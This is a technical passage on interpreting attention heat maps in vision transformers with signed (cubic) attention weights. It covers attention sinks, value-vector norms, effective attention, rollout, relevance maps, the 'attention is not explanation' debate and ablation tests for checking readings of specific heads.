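K is 100% if each key gets the same weight from every query, and about 0.5% (1/196) for independent random weights that average zero. K also depends on whether we calculate it from weights or scores. For the column with cubed weights of 1.728 and 0.512, it is 77% from the weights and 96% from the scores.

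Signed weights need a second measure because opposite signs can cancel in the column means. If half of the queries use one pattern of weights and the other half use the same pattern with its signs reversed, the column means and K are zero, but the head still adds one shared vector to half of the tokens and subtracts it from the rest. More generally, the weights may have the form w_i u_j, where u_j is the shared pattern over keys and w_i is its strength for each query. The second measure is the largest squared singular value of the weight matrix divided by the sum of all its squared singular values, which gives the share of the total squared weight that the best pattern of this form explains.

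| Attention weights | Explained by column means | Explained by one pattern with varying strength |
|---|---|---|
| One vertical line | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical lines with signs reversed for half of the queries | 0% | 100% |
| The same weight everywhere | 100% | 100% |
| Each patch attends evenly to its whole image row | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Each patch attends only to itself | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Uniform attention gets a perfect score without any visible lines. Subtracting the mean of the whole matrix from every weight before computing K avoids this, although K is then undefined for perfectly uniform weights.

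These measures should be computed for each image before averaging. Suppose the column pattern is the same in every image, while the rest of each weight varies independently around zero and has four times as much squared weight. The column means then explain about 20% of the squared weight in each image's matrix. Averaging the maps of 128 images reduces the varying part's squared weight to 4/128 of the column pattern's, so the column means explain 97% of the averaged map. The published map is also an average, so its lines don't show that the head's attention depends only on the key in any particular image.

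### The position of the key or its content

A head's vertical lines stay at the same indices in every image if it responds to the key's position, but move with the objects if it responds to content such as fur or sky. The simplest check is to compare the column means of individual images before averaging across images. Even stable lines don't prove that position is the cause, because photographs have regular layouts.

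Shifting the image separates the two explanations more clearly. Taking a second crop of a large photograph, starting 32 pixels higher than the first, moves everything in the picture down by two patches. Lines that depend on content move 28 places to the right on the heat map, while lines that depend on position stay where they are. The shift should be a multiple of 16 pixels so that each patch contains the same pixels as before. Cropping from a larger photograph also avoids blank borders, which could attract attention.

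In softmax models, vertical lines often depend on content. Li and colleagues' catalogue of attention patterns lists them among those that vary from image to image. By layer 12, it is also harder to tell what a line depends on than in the first layer, because a token contains information from many other patches as well as its own.

### Key-only attention in earlier networks

Before vision transformers existed, researchers had found attention that ignores the query in non-local blocks, which are attention modules added to convolutional networks. In *GCNet*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2019) plotted the attention maps of different query positions in the same image and found that they were almost identical. They also measured the average cosine distance between maps, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for opposite ones. In an object detector with the usual softmax block,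 the distance was 0.402 between the input vectors at different positions but only 0.020 between their attention maps, so the differences between inputs had little effect on where the block attended.

Another of their blocks divided the dot products of queries and keys by the number of positions instead of using softmax, which allows negative weights. The distance between its attention maps was 0.015, so key-only attention can develop without softmax. Saratchandran and colleagues later tested a similar mechanism, the scaled raw score. The effect was weaker for this block in video classification, where the distance was 0.099, compared with 0.004 for the softmax block.

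Cao and colleagues then replaced the separate maps with one map shared by all queries. The detector's precision was 38.1 with the shared map and 38.0 with the original block. On ImageNet, accuracy was 77.28% with the shared map, 77.20% with the original block and 76.88% with neither. Replacing the cubic head's weights with their column means would be a similar test.

The choice of keys also mattered little. In a later version of the detector with many such blocks, precision rose from 37.2 to 39.4 with learned key weights, and to 39.1 when each block gave every position a plain average of the image. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving every position a summary of the whole image. If the same holds for a key-only head in a vision transformer, we may learn little about how it helps from exactly where its lines fall.

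Yin and colleagues trained the column term and the interaction separately on street scenes, where the network must label every pixel. They scored each by the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Attention block | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Interaction only | 77.5 |
| Both terms in one softmax | 78.5 |
| Column term only | 79.3 |
| Both terms, computed separately | 80.5 |

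The column term alone worked better than the standard block. It learned to attend to object boundaries, with 46% of its attention on boundary pixels, compared with 13.5% for a random map. Because this key-only attention depends on content, vertical lines alone do not show that a head uses position. The interaction instead learned to connect pixels within regions of the same category.

Yin and colleagues attribute the standard block's poor result to softmax, which turns the sum of the two terms into a product, exp(β + γ) = exp(β)·exp(γ). Where one factor is close to zero, the other receives almost no gradient and barely learns. In cubic attention, the gradient is proportional to (β + γ)², so both terms learn slowly wherever their sum is close to zero, even if each is large.

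Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Spatial Attention Mechanisms in Deep Networks*, similarly split attention into four terms. The first compares the content of the query with the content of the key, the second combines the query's content with relative position, the third uses only the key's content, and the fourth uses only relative position. They trained networks with all 16 combinations of these terms. Attention with all four terms raised the precision of an object detector from 36.4 to 38.8. Removing the comparison of query and key content left precision at 38.8 and lowered the overlap score for street scenes only from 76.7 to 76.6.

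Most of the improvement came from the two terms that ignore the query's content. Of these, only the key-content term produces vertical lines. The relative-position term produces diagonals because it still depends on where the query is. In translation, however, comparing query and key content was essential when the model had to match words in one language with words in another.

All the image and video experiments added attention to convolutional networks, whose other layers already connect neighbouring pixels. In a vision transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between patches, so it would be surprising if most heads ignored the query, though it is much more plausible that a single head in the last layer does.

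### Attention sinks

Vertical lines also appear when most queries give a large share of their attention to the same token, whatever it depicts. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and in language models it is usually the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks in vision transformers often fall on uninformative patches, such as those showing a uniform background.

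The usual explanation starts from the fact that softmax weights sum to 1. A head that has nothing useful to add for some query must still put its attention somewhere, and it can avoid changing the token by choosing a key with a value vector close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* calls this an adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" instruction in computing, and proves that the value vector has to be small. If a sink receives a share of at least 1 − ε, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector has length at most

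(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

For a sink with 95% of the attention, an output of length at most 0.1 and V = 1, the limit is 0.158.

By contrast, a sink with an ordinary value vector sends nearly the same vector to all tokens, as in the broadcast described earlier. The two kinds of sink can look identical in a heat map, so readers need the value vectors to distinguish them. In a giant version of DINOv2, *A Unifying View* found sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length in the early and middle layers. The deeper layers had sinks with ordinary value vectors, and their outputs were almost the same for every token.

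Setting a sink's value vector to zero changed the final patch tokens considerably for broadcast sinks but hardly at all for NOP sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than setting it to zero. The broadcast vector was therefore largely the same for all images, more like a constant added by the head than a summary of the image.

The 2026 report *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares sinks across several models. In DINOv2, the four patches in the top left 2×2 square became sinks in every image. The strongest received up to 292 times as much attention as the median token. In a 14×14 grid, these patches would have indices 0, 1, 14 and 15, so the map would show two pairs of vertical lines near its left edge.

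The researchers tested whether position caused these sinks by swapping the position embeddings of the corner patches with those of patches in the centre. Before the swap, the corner patches had an attention score of 80.3 and the central patches 1.0. Afterwards, the corner patches had a score of 1.7 and the central patches 79.8. The sinks followed the position embeddings rather than the image content, and disappeared when the researchers set all position embeddings to zero. The same swap could show whether the lines in the cubic model depend on position.

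Other models had sinks elsewhere. In SigLIP, which matches images with captions, the four strongest were in the bottom left corner, near the end of the raster order. In CLIP, the main sink was the class token in the early and final layers, and patches that varied from image to image in the middle layers. The report attributes SigLIP's corner sinks to its lack of a class token, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 has a class token and still developed corner sinks.

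A strong line may also have no effect on the prediction. In CLIP, zeroing up to eight of the sink patches in the middle layers left accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% for the unchanged model.

### Sinks when rows need not sum to 1

The usual explanation for sinks, that a head needs a special token to absorb unused attention, doesn't apply to cubic attention. A cubic head with nothing to add can give every key a score close to zero. Even if all 196 scores had an absolute value of 0.2, the absolute weights in the row would add up to only 196 × 0.008/14, or about 0.11.

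Experiments with other activations support this reasoning. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a task in which a head should act only at a trigger token. At all other tokens, a small softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token. The same model with ReLU attention was about as accurate, but its attention to the first token stayed near zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that language models with sigmoid attention, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, developed sinks only when their rows were normalised. *Softpick* (2025) describes a variant of softmax that can set every weight in a row to zero. With this variant, no head met the criteria for a sink, and one head was completely inactive on some texts.

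None of these experiments used cubic attention, and most used text. They make it unlikely that the lines in layer 12, head 6 come from a requirement that each row of weights have a fixed sum, but they don't rule out key-only attention that developed for another reason. For example, the non-local block without softmax also had no fixed row sums, yet it gave all queries nearly the same map. If the lines in the cubic head come from a broadcast, the keys with strong lines should have value vectors of ordinary length, which is easy to check.

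In Cog Attention, the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so an idle head can't set them all to zero. Instead of using a sink, it can give opposite weights to two tokens with similar value vectors so that their contributions cancel.

In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) measured how often signed attention gives a negative weight to the start token, the usual attention sink in language models. In models with 125 million parameters, the weight was negative in 50% of heads with Cog Attention and 41% with differential attention, averaged over tokens and layers.

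A negative weight on the start token subtracts the token's value vector instead of eliminating it. Negative weights therefore don't support the inference by Kobyzev and colleagues that both methods aggressively eliminate attention to the start token. The 50% for Cog Attention is what we would expect by chance, because training is equally likely to produce a head or its sign-reversed equivalent, however important the start token is. The 41% for differential attention is more informative, because the signs in that mechanism can't all be reversed. In those heads, the subtracted map gave the start token more weight, after multiplication by λ, than the other map did.

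### Do low key indices matter most for classification?

The claim about low key indices depends on how the model predicts the class. After the attention step in layer 12, no information passes between tokens, because the feed-forward network processes each one separately. If the classifier uses only the class token's output, the model discards the outputs for all 196 patches.

A full map of layer 12 would then have 197×197 = 38,809 cells, and only the 197 in the class token's row could affect the prediction. If the published map covers only the patches, as its stated size of 196 suggests, none of its cells could affect the prediction. In that case, the vertical lines would show how the patches collect information that the classifier never uses.

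If the model reads the class from the class token, that would also suggest a simple origin for the vertical lines. Training would adjust the query matrix and bias of layer 12 only to give the class token a useful query, because no other query in that layer affects the loss. The patches use the same matrix and bias, so if the bias or a feature shared by all tokens accounts for most of the query, the patches will produce nearly the same row of weights as the class token. The map would then show vertical lines even though broadcasting to the patches served no purpose. The lines might still indicate which keys the class token uses, but it would be better to look at that token's row directly.

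If the classifier instead averages the final patch tokens, every row counts. The average of the head's outputs is

(1/N) Σ_i o_i = Σ_j ū_j v_j,

so a key's direct contribution to the average is its column mean multiplied by its value vector. The lines are then relevant, but they are only half of the product. Suppose one key has a column mean of 0.1 and a value vector that would raise the class score by 0.2 at weight 1. Another has a column mean of 0.03 and a value vector that would raise it by 2. The first has the stronger line and contributes 0.02, while the second contributes 0.06. The feed-forward network in layer 12 can change these effects further.

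Saratchandran and colleagues do not say which readout they used. The class token is more likely, since their model apparently had one, but a model with a class token can still average its patches instead.

The meaning of a low index is also uncertain, because key 0 may be the class token rather than a patch. Even a line for a top patch doesn't show that the top of the image matters, because by layer 12 the patch's token may have collected information from the whole image. *A Unifying View* notes that some sinks are thought to gather global information and pass it on.

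The published heat map therefore doesn't support the claim that low key indices matter most for classification. With a class-token readout, it probably shows the wrong rows, and with an averaged readout, it leaves out the value vectors. The claim could still be true for this model. A test would compute each key's contribution to the class score, using the class token's row or the column means depending on the readout, and compare patches at the top of the image with the rest over many images. That test would cover only one of the layer's 12 heads, so the other 11 would need the same calculation before anyone could say which part of the image matters most.

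## Why a heat map can differ from what the model uses

A heat map can show every attention weight correctly and still mislead readers about which patches affect the prediction. A weight's effect depends on the value vector it multiplies, other weights in the same row can cancel that effect, and other layers change what the weight refers to. Signed weights make some of these problems worse.

### A large weight on a small value vector

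A head's output passes through its part of the layer's output matrix, W_O, before the layer adds it to the token. If f_j = W_O v_j is the value vector after this step, the head adds Σ_j a_ij f_j to token i. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each term in this sum,

‖a_ij f_j‖ = |a_ij| ‖f_j‖,

instead of the weight alone.

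They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Within a head, the length of f_j typically varied by 22% around its mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Many heads give a large weight to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Short vectors therefore largely offset the separator's high weights, and looking at weights alone exaggerates its role much more than that of ordinary words.

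Translation offers an independent check because human annotators can mark which German and English words correspond. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched each word to the one with the largest attention weight, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Matching each word to the one with the longest term instead reduced the error rate to 25.0%. The standard deviations over five training runs were 3.7 and 1.5 points, so the improvement is not much larger than the variation between runs. Averaged over all layers, the error rate fell from 68.5% to 60.4%.

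Because ‖f_j‖ depends only on the key, this correction multiplies every entry in a given column of the heat map by the same number. A diagonal band keeps its shape, although its brightness may vary along its length. A vertical line can disappear, and a faint column can become a strong line. The correction therefore matters more for interpreting layer 12, head 6 than for interpreting layer 2, head 8.

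Lengths don't show whether the terms reinforce or cancel each other. The earlier example had the scores 2, 0.5 and −2 and the value vectors (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). Here we also assume that W_O leaves the vectors unchanged.

| Activation | Sum of the lengths | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| Cube, divided by 14 | 3.64 | 1.14 |

With the cube, more than two thirds of the total length cancels, compared with almost none with softmax. Small value vectors are no more of a problem for signed attention than for softmax, but the remedy works less well for signed attention.

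*Contribution Weights* (2026) analyzed Llama language models and found that attention weights overstate the first token's contribution. Including the lengths of the value vectors reduced the overstatement, and including their directions as well reduced it further.

A simple way to include direction in a signed head is to project each term onto the head's total output o_i (after W_O):

share of token j = a_ij (f_j · o_i) / ‖o_i‖².

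The shares add up to 1. In the cubic example they are 53.5%, 0.1% and 46.5%, so the third token supplies almost half of the output despite its weight of −0.57. Reversing the signs of the whole head doesn't change the shares. However, individual shares can be negative or greater than 1, and they become unstable when the output is close to zero.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three tokens have scalar values of 1, 1 and 2. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (5.5, −4.5, 0) both sum to 1 and give an output of 1. Softmax can't produce the second set because it contains a negative weight, but different softmax weights can also give the same output, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0).

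Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed how much freedom of this kind a head has. Adding numbers z_j to the weights in a row leaves the output unchanged if

Σ_j z_j v_j = 0.

In ViT-B, each value vector has 64 entries, so this is a system of 64 equations with 196 unknowns, which has at least 196 − 64 = 132 independent solutions. Under softmax, the z_j must also sum to zero, which leaves at least 131. No weight may fall below zero either, so the possible softmax rows fill only a limited region. If weights can have any sign and size, we can add any multiple of any of the 132 solutions.

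The difference between an image's heat map and what the model uses matters most where patches look alike. Suppose two patches of clear sky have the same value vector. A softmax head can shift weight from one to the other without changing the output, but their combined weight can't exceed 1. A signed head could give one patch a weight of +5 and the other −5. They would be the darkest red and blue cells in the row, but their contributions to the output would cancel. This makes the objection to heat maps much stronger for signed attention. Adding up the weights of patches with similar value vectors would reveal such a pair.

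Brunner and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, effective attention, which removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output by subtracting the row's projection onto the solutions z. In the example with the values 1, 1 and 2, both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (5.5, −4.5, 0) become (1/6, 1/6, 1/3), which still gives an output of 1.

The third token now has the largest weight, although both original rows gave it a weight of zero. If its value rose from 2 to 3, the original rows would still output 1, but the effective row would output 4/3. Effective attention finds the shortest row that produces the observed output, which may differ from the row the head used, so it can mislead a reader who wants to know how the output would respond if a patch changed.

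In BERT, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two become less similar as texts get longer. Effective attention lacked the peak that ordinary attention showed on the separator token in the middle layers. This is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured for that token. In a ViT-B, converting to effective attention would remove about 132/196, or 67%, of the squared length of a row of weights pointing in a random direction.

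Effective weights can be negative even in a softmax model. For the values 3, −1 and 0, the attention row (0.5, 0.5, 0) has effective weights (0.3, −0.1, 0). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) modifies the projection so that each row still sums to 1. This change has no obvious purpose in cubic attention, where rows have no fixed sum.

A head can't produce every row of weights that linear algebra allows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head could compute them from queries and keys. With 64 numbers per query and key, the matrix of scores has rank at most 64. To test an alternative matrix of cubic weights, one can divide the weights by the scale c, take the cube root of each and check whether the resulting matrix has rank at most 64.

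Counting unknowns gives a rough idea of how freely the attention weights can vary without changing the head's output. For one image, a 196×196 score matrix of rank 64 has 20,992 free numbers. Keeping the output the same imposes 196×64 = 12,544 conditions, so many alternatives remain. But the head uses the same query and key matrices for every image. These have about 94,000 free numbers in total, while eight images impose 100,352 conditions. Alternative weights are therefore easy to find for a single image, but a different head that gives the same outputs on a whole data set is much harder to find, apart from trivial changes such as reversing all the signs.

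### What a deep token represents

By layer 12, the token for patch 47 has passed through 11 layers that each mixed in information from other patches. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT token still came from the original word at its position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the original one in 30% of cases.

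Tokens don't lose their identity entirely, though. A learned linear map applied to the final tokens could still identify 93% of the original words within their sentences. These figures are for text, and neighbouring patches of an image may be harder to tell apart.

Attention rollout tries to trace deep tokens back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer and allow for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If Ā is the averaged attention matrix and I the identity matrix, each layer becomes

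Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I.

Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the rollout. Each entry sums the strengths of all paths from an input token to a token in a later layer, where a path's strength is the product of its weights. Suppose the output token gives weights of 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C, and B and C give weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to patch A. Ignoring the residual connections, A's share of the output token is 0.6×0.5 + 0.4×0.2 = 0.38.

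Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the prediction. The final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. For a sentiment model, the correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They caution that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

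With signed weights, the path products can cancel. Suppose B and C each give patch A a weight of 0.4, and the output token gives B a weight of +0.5 and C a weight of −0.5. The paths through B and C contribute +0.2 and −0.2, so rollout gives A a total of 0.

If both later weights belong to the same head, and B and C carry identical information from A, then A's contributions through B and C do cancel. But each token passes through a feed-forward network between the two attention steps. If that network keeps A's information in B and suppresses it in C, A still affects the output.

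If the weights +0.5 and −0.5 belong to different heads, the zero is meaningless, because reversing the signs of the second head's queries and values changes its weight to +0.5 without changing the model's output. A's total before averaging over the heads is then 0.4 instead of 0. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different signed rollouts.

Signed products also can't represent proportions of information, which must lie between 0 and 1. Normalising the rows doesn't solve this. For example, the cubes of 2, 0.5 and −2 are 8, 0.125 and −8, and dividing them by their sum gives 64, 1 and −64. Dividing the absolute values by their total instead gives 49.6%, 0.8% and 49.6%. These percentages can serve as proportions and don't change when a head is reversed, but a rollout based on them can't show when two paths cancel.

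Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input to the output. It also needs absolute values, because a pipe can't have a negative capacity. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "flow" more narrowly, to mean what the rollout matrix passes along, not the exact changes in the model's tokens.

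Rollout has practical problems in softmax vision transformers too. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that most rollout-based methods did worse than the best gradient-based methods for images. Multiplying small numbers across many layers can bring the result close to zero. One rollout-based method produced almost blank maps for a ViT-Base and scored below a random ranking of the patches.

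Their remedy is to start an attribution method at each layer in turn and add the resulting maps. Starting only from the middle layer worked best overall, because the earlier layers added noise. In a 12-layer model, a map started from the middle layer would leave out layer 2, head 8. A good map of which patches affect the prediction may therefore show nothing about what an early head does.

### Relevance maps and negative contributions

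Rollout gives the same map whichever class one asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, also point out that it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passes it back through the network according to how much each part contributed. In each layer, they combine the relevance R of the attention weights with ∇A, the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights:

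Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means negative results become zero. Multiplying the matrices across layers then gives a map for the chosen class.

A later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, applies to a wider range of transformers. As Cui and colleagues describe it, this method uses the attention weights themselves in place of R and sets negative gradients to zero:

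Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A)⁺ ⊙ A.

Under softmax, attention weights are never negative, so removing negative gradients has the same effect as removing negative products of gradient and weight. In a signed head, the two methods can give opposite results. The table uses the earlier example of a head that affects the "dog" score. The gradient here is the effect a token's value vector would have on that score at a weight of 1.

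| Weight | Gradient | Actual contribution | Negative products removed | Negative gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing negative gradients deletes the head's positive contribution to "dog" in the last row and keeps the negative contribution in the third row, which the method was meant to discard. Removing negative products avoids both errors.

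Applied unchanged to a signed head, the 2020 method can produce two different maps for the same model. Reversing the head's signs changes the sign of each gradient but not the relevance R, so ∇A ⊙ R changes sign too, and the method now keeps only the entries it previously discarded.

Even with the right formula, a heat map that discards negative contributions misrepresents a head that makes comparisons. For example, the head described earlier compares the brightness of the left and right halves of an image row, and outputs 0 when the whole row is bright. If brightness on the left counts towards the class, the left half of that row contributes +0.35 and the right half −0.35. A map with only positive contributions shows the left half as evidence for the class, although the head has no net effect. Softmax heads can have opposing contributions too, but a head with signed weights can produce them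 even when the value vectors are identical.

Cui and colleagues compared three ways of treating the gradient in a softmax ViT-Base. When they used absolute gradients, the maps didn't differ clearly between classes. When they kept all signs, maps of images with two kinds of animal showed one in red and the other in blue, with less background noise than when they used only positive gradients. But keeping all signs gave poor maps for images with a single class. Cui and colleagues suggest that the scores for all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, so no other region represents the competing classes. They got clearer maps by choosing a specific competing class and comparing the two scores. Their evidence is mainly example images.

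The full product ∇A ⊙ A doesn't change when a head is reversed, so within one layer it solves the problem of arbitrary signs. But if such maps are multiplied across layers, a path with an entry of −0.5 in both layers counts as +0.25, even though each step lowers the class score. Adding the layers' maps avoids this, but each map describes the tokens entering its layer, which already mix many patches.

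*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, a method that shows both supporting and opposing regions, and tests it by removing all 196 patches one at a time. If a map identifies the important patches correctly, performance should drop quickly when those patches are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. The score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backwards through the network, and AGCAM is another attribution method.

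| Images | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

Rollout did worst on all three collections and was furthest behind on the two-class ones, probably because it can't give different maps for different classes. AGCAM came close to BiCAM, so keeping negative contributions is unlikely to explain most of BiCAM's improvement over rollout.

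### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before vision transformers existed, language researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that, if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then applied a single attention step before the classifier.

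Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37, compared with 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Moving the attention from "waste" to "was" in one negative review left the prediction unchanged. Many other texts allowed similar changes, often to almost entirely different weights. In some cases, such as recognising diabetes from medical notes, changing the weights did change positive predictions.

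Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients aren't a perfect measure of importance and that the model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made the second point their main objection. A trained network computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text. This is much easier than finding another model that behaves the same way on all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

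One way to check whether a model needs attention at all is to give every word equal weight. Doing this lowered the score for classifying news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights in this task reveals little about attention. For film reviews, the score fell from 0.902 to 0.879.

They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights usually couldn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment without changing the predictions. They also used the weights to guide a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitation model. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. For classifying types of anaemia, however,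 the imitation weights worked just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its prediction. Reading the 14 bands as same-row attention is plausible because the image has 14 rows, but that doesn't establish that the reading is faithful.

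Signed weights strengthen the argument that different weights can produce the same output, because opposite changes of any size can cancel. The reply that a head must be able to compute the alternative weights applies equally to signed attention. Shuffling the weights, another of Jain and Wallace's tests, may give a result more favourable to signed attention. In the three-token example, swapping the first and third weights changes the softmax output by about half its length and the cubic output by twice its length. Absolute weights are the right choice for comparisons with other measures of importance, because signed weights would rank the tokens that a head subtracts most strongly as the least important.

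Recent work on vision transformers mostly treats raw attention as incomplete evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes it as a partial view of how information moves through the model. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tried attention maps as a less computationally demanding substitute for discarding tokens and measuring the effect, but recommends using them only as qualitative illustrations.

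*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is closer to the model's own computation than gradient-based methods are, because attention matrices are part of the mechanism that carries information to the class token. This is a good reason to study attention, but the weights still don't measure importance, because the computation also depends on value vectors and feed-forward networks.

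Some researchers still use attention maps to infer what a model relies on. van der Wal and colleagues show an image that standard models correctly classify as a cat without attending to the cat, and conclude that these models often rely on the background. The models may do so, but the background tokens may also have received information about the cat in earlier layers, and the map doesn't show which explanation is right. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the wider debate has moved towards experiments that change attention heads and measure the effect on the model. To test the cat example, one could replace the background and see whether the prediction changes.

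## Testing a reading by changing the attention weights

A reading of a heat map implies that some properties of the weights matter to the model and others don't. For instance, if layer 2, head 8 attends within image rows, the model should do about as well without the head's weights between patches in different rows. We can test this by changing those weights in the trained network and measuring the effect on its predictions.

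In language research, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced attention matrices in pretrained transformers with constant ones, each averaged over many unlabelled texts. The change in performance indicated how much a model relied on attention that adapts to its input. Testing a cubic head requires several replacements, because the claims about bands, vertical lines and signs lead to different predictions.

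### Measuring the effect of a change

The head first computes its cubic weights as usual. We then change them, multiply the changed weights by the value vectors, and let the rest of the network run without any further training. The loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Write L_edit for the average loss after the change, L_0 for the loss of the original model, and L_removed for the loss when the head's output is zero. The share of the head's effect that survives the change is

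(L_removed − L_edit) / (L_removed − L_0).

A share of 100% means that the change did no harm, and 0% means that it did as much harm as removing the head. The share is negative if the change does more harm than removing the head. We should choose a passing mark, such as 80%, before running the test so that the prediction can fail.

Accuracy is too coarse for this purpose. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), a vision transformer without attention blocks reached 69.2%, and an unmodified one reached 78.2%. If those 9 points were spread evenly over 144 heads, each head would account for about 0.06 points, or 31 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The loss changes even when the model gives the same answer with less confidence. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used log-probabilities for this reason when removing heads from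 GPT-2 small, a language model. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of sums right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. It got 99.5% of a copying task right, so its confidence could drop considerably while nearly every answer stayed the same.

### Replacing the bands

To test the same-row reading, we set every weight between different image rows to zero. If the reading is right, most of the head's effect should remain. Same-column attention is the obvious alternative, so a second run should keep only the same-column weights, which should not preserve most of the effect. Each patch's weight on itself belongs to both sets, so a third run keeps only those 196 weights to show how much of either result they explain.

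A stricter test is whether the head applies one fixed pattern everywhere. We replace each weight with the average over all pairs of patches that have the same row and column displacement. The averages should come from images outside the test set, so that they contain no information about the image being classified. If the same-row weights are enough but these averages are not, the head attends within the row, but its weights also depend on content or absolute position.

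Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used a pattern for language models that combines bands and vertical lines. It gives query i and key j a weight proportional to

exp(α_j + ρ_{i−j}),

where α depends only on the key's position and ρ only on its distance from the query. An image version would need 196 numbers for the keys and 27×27 = 729 for the displacements, 925 in all. For a cubic head, one would fit the cube of the sum instead of the exponential.

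They replaced a quarter of the heads in a model with 124 million parameters halfway through training, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended up only 0.77% higher. Choosing the heads at random, with the same number per layer, nearly doubled the increase. But up to that replacement rate, random patterns of the same form did almost as well as the fitted ones. The model kept training after the replacement, so it could adapt to any pattern. A test of a reading therefore has to keep the weights of the rest of the network fixed.

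### Replacing the vertical lines

The key-only reading of layer 12, head 6 combines two claims, and they need separate tests.

We test the claim that the query doesn't matter by replacing every row of an image's attention matrix with the matrix's column means. We test the claim that only position matters by using column means averaged over other images instead. If the first replacement preserves the head's effect and the second doesn't, the head ignores the query but responds to the content of the keys. The published reading requires both replacements to preserve the effect.

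Averaging also makes the weights smaller. If the column means explain a share K of the squared weights, the replacement has √K times the original norm. With K = 64%, the norm falls to 80% of its original value, and multiplying the replacement by 1.25 restores it. Running the test both with and without this correction is worthwhile, since the head may have failed only because the weights were smaller.

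If the classifier uses only the class token, changing the patches' rows in layer 12 can't affect the prediction, so the test would appear to succeed regardless. In that case, the change has to include the class token's own row. Replacing it with the mean of the 196 patch rows is a fair test, since the mean doesn't include that row.
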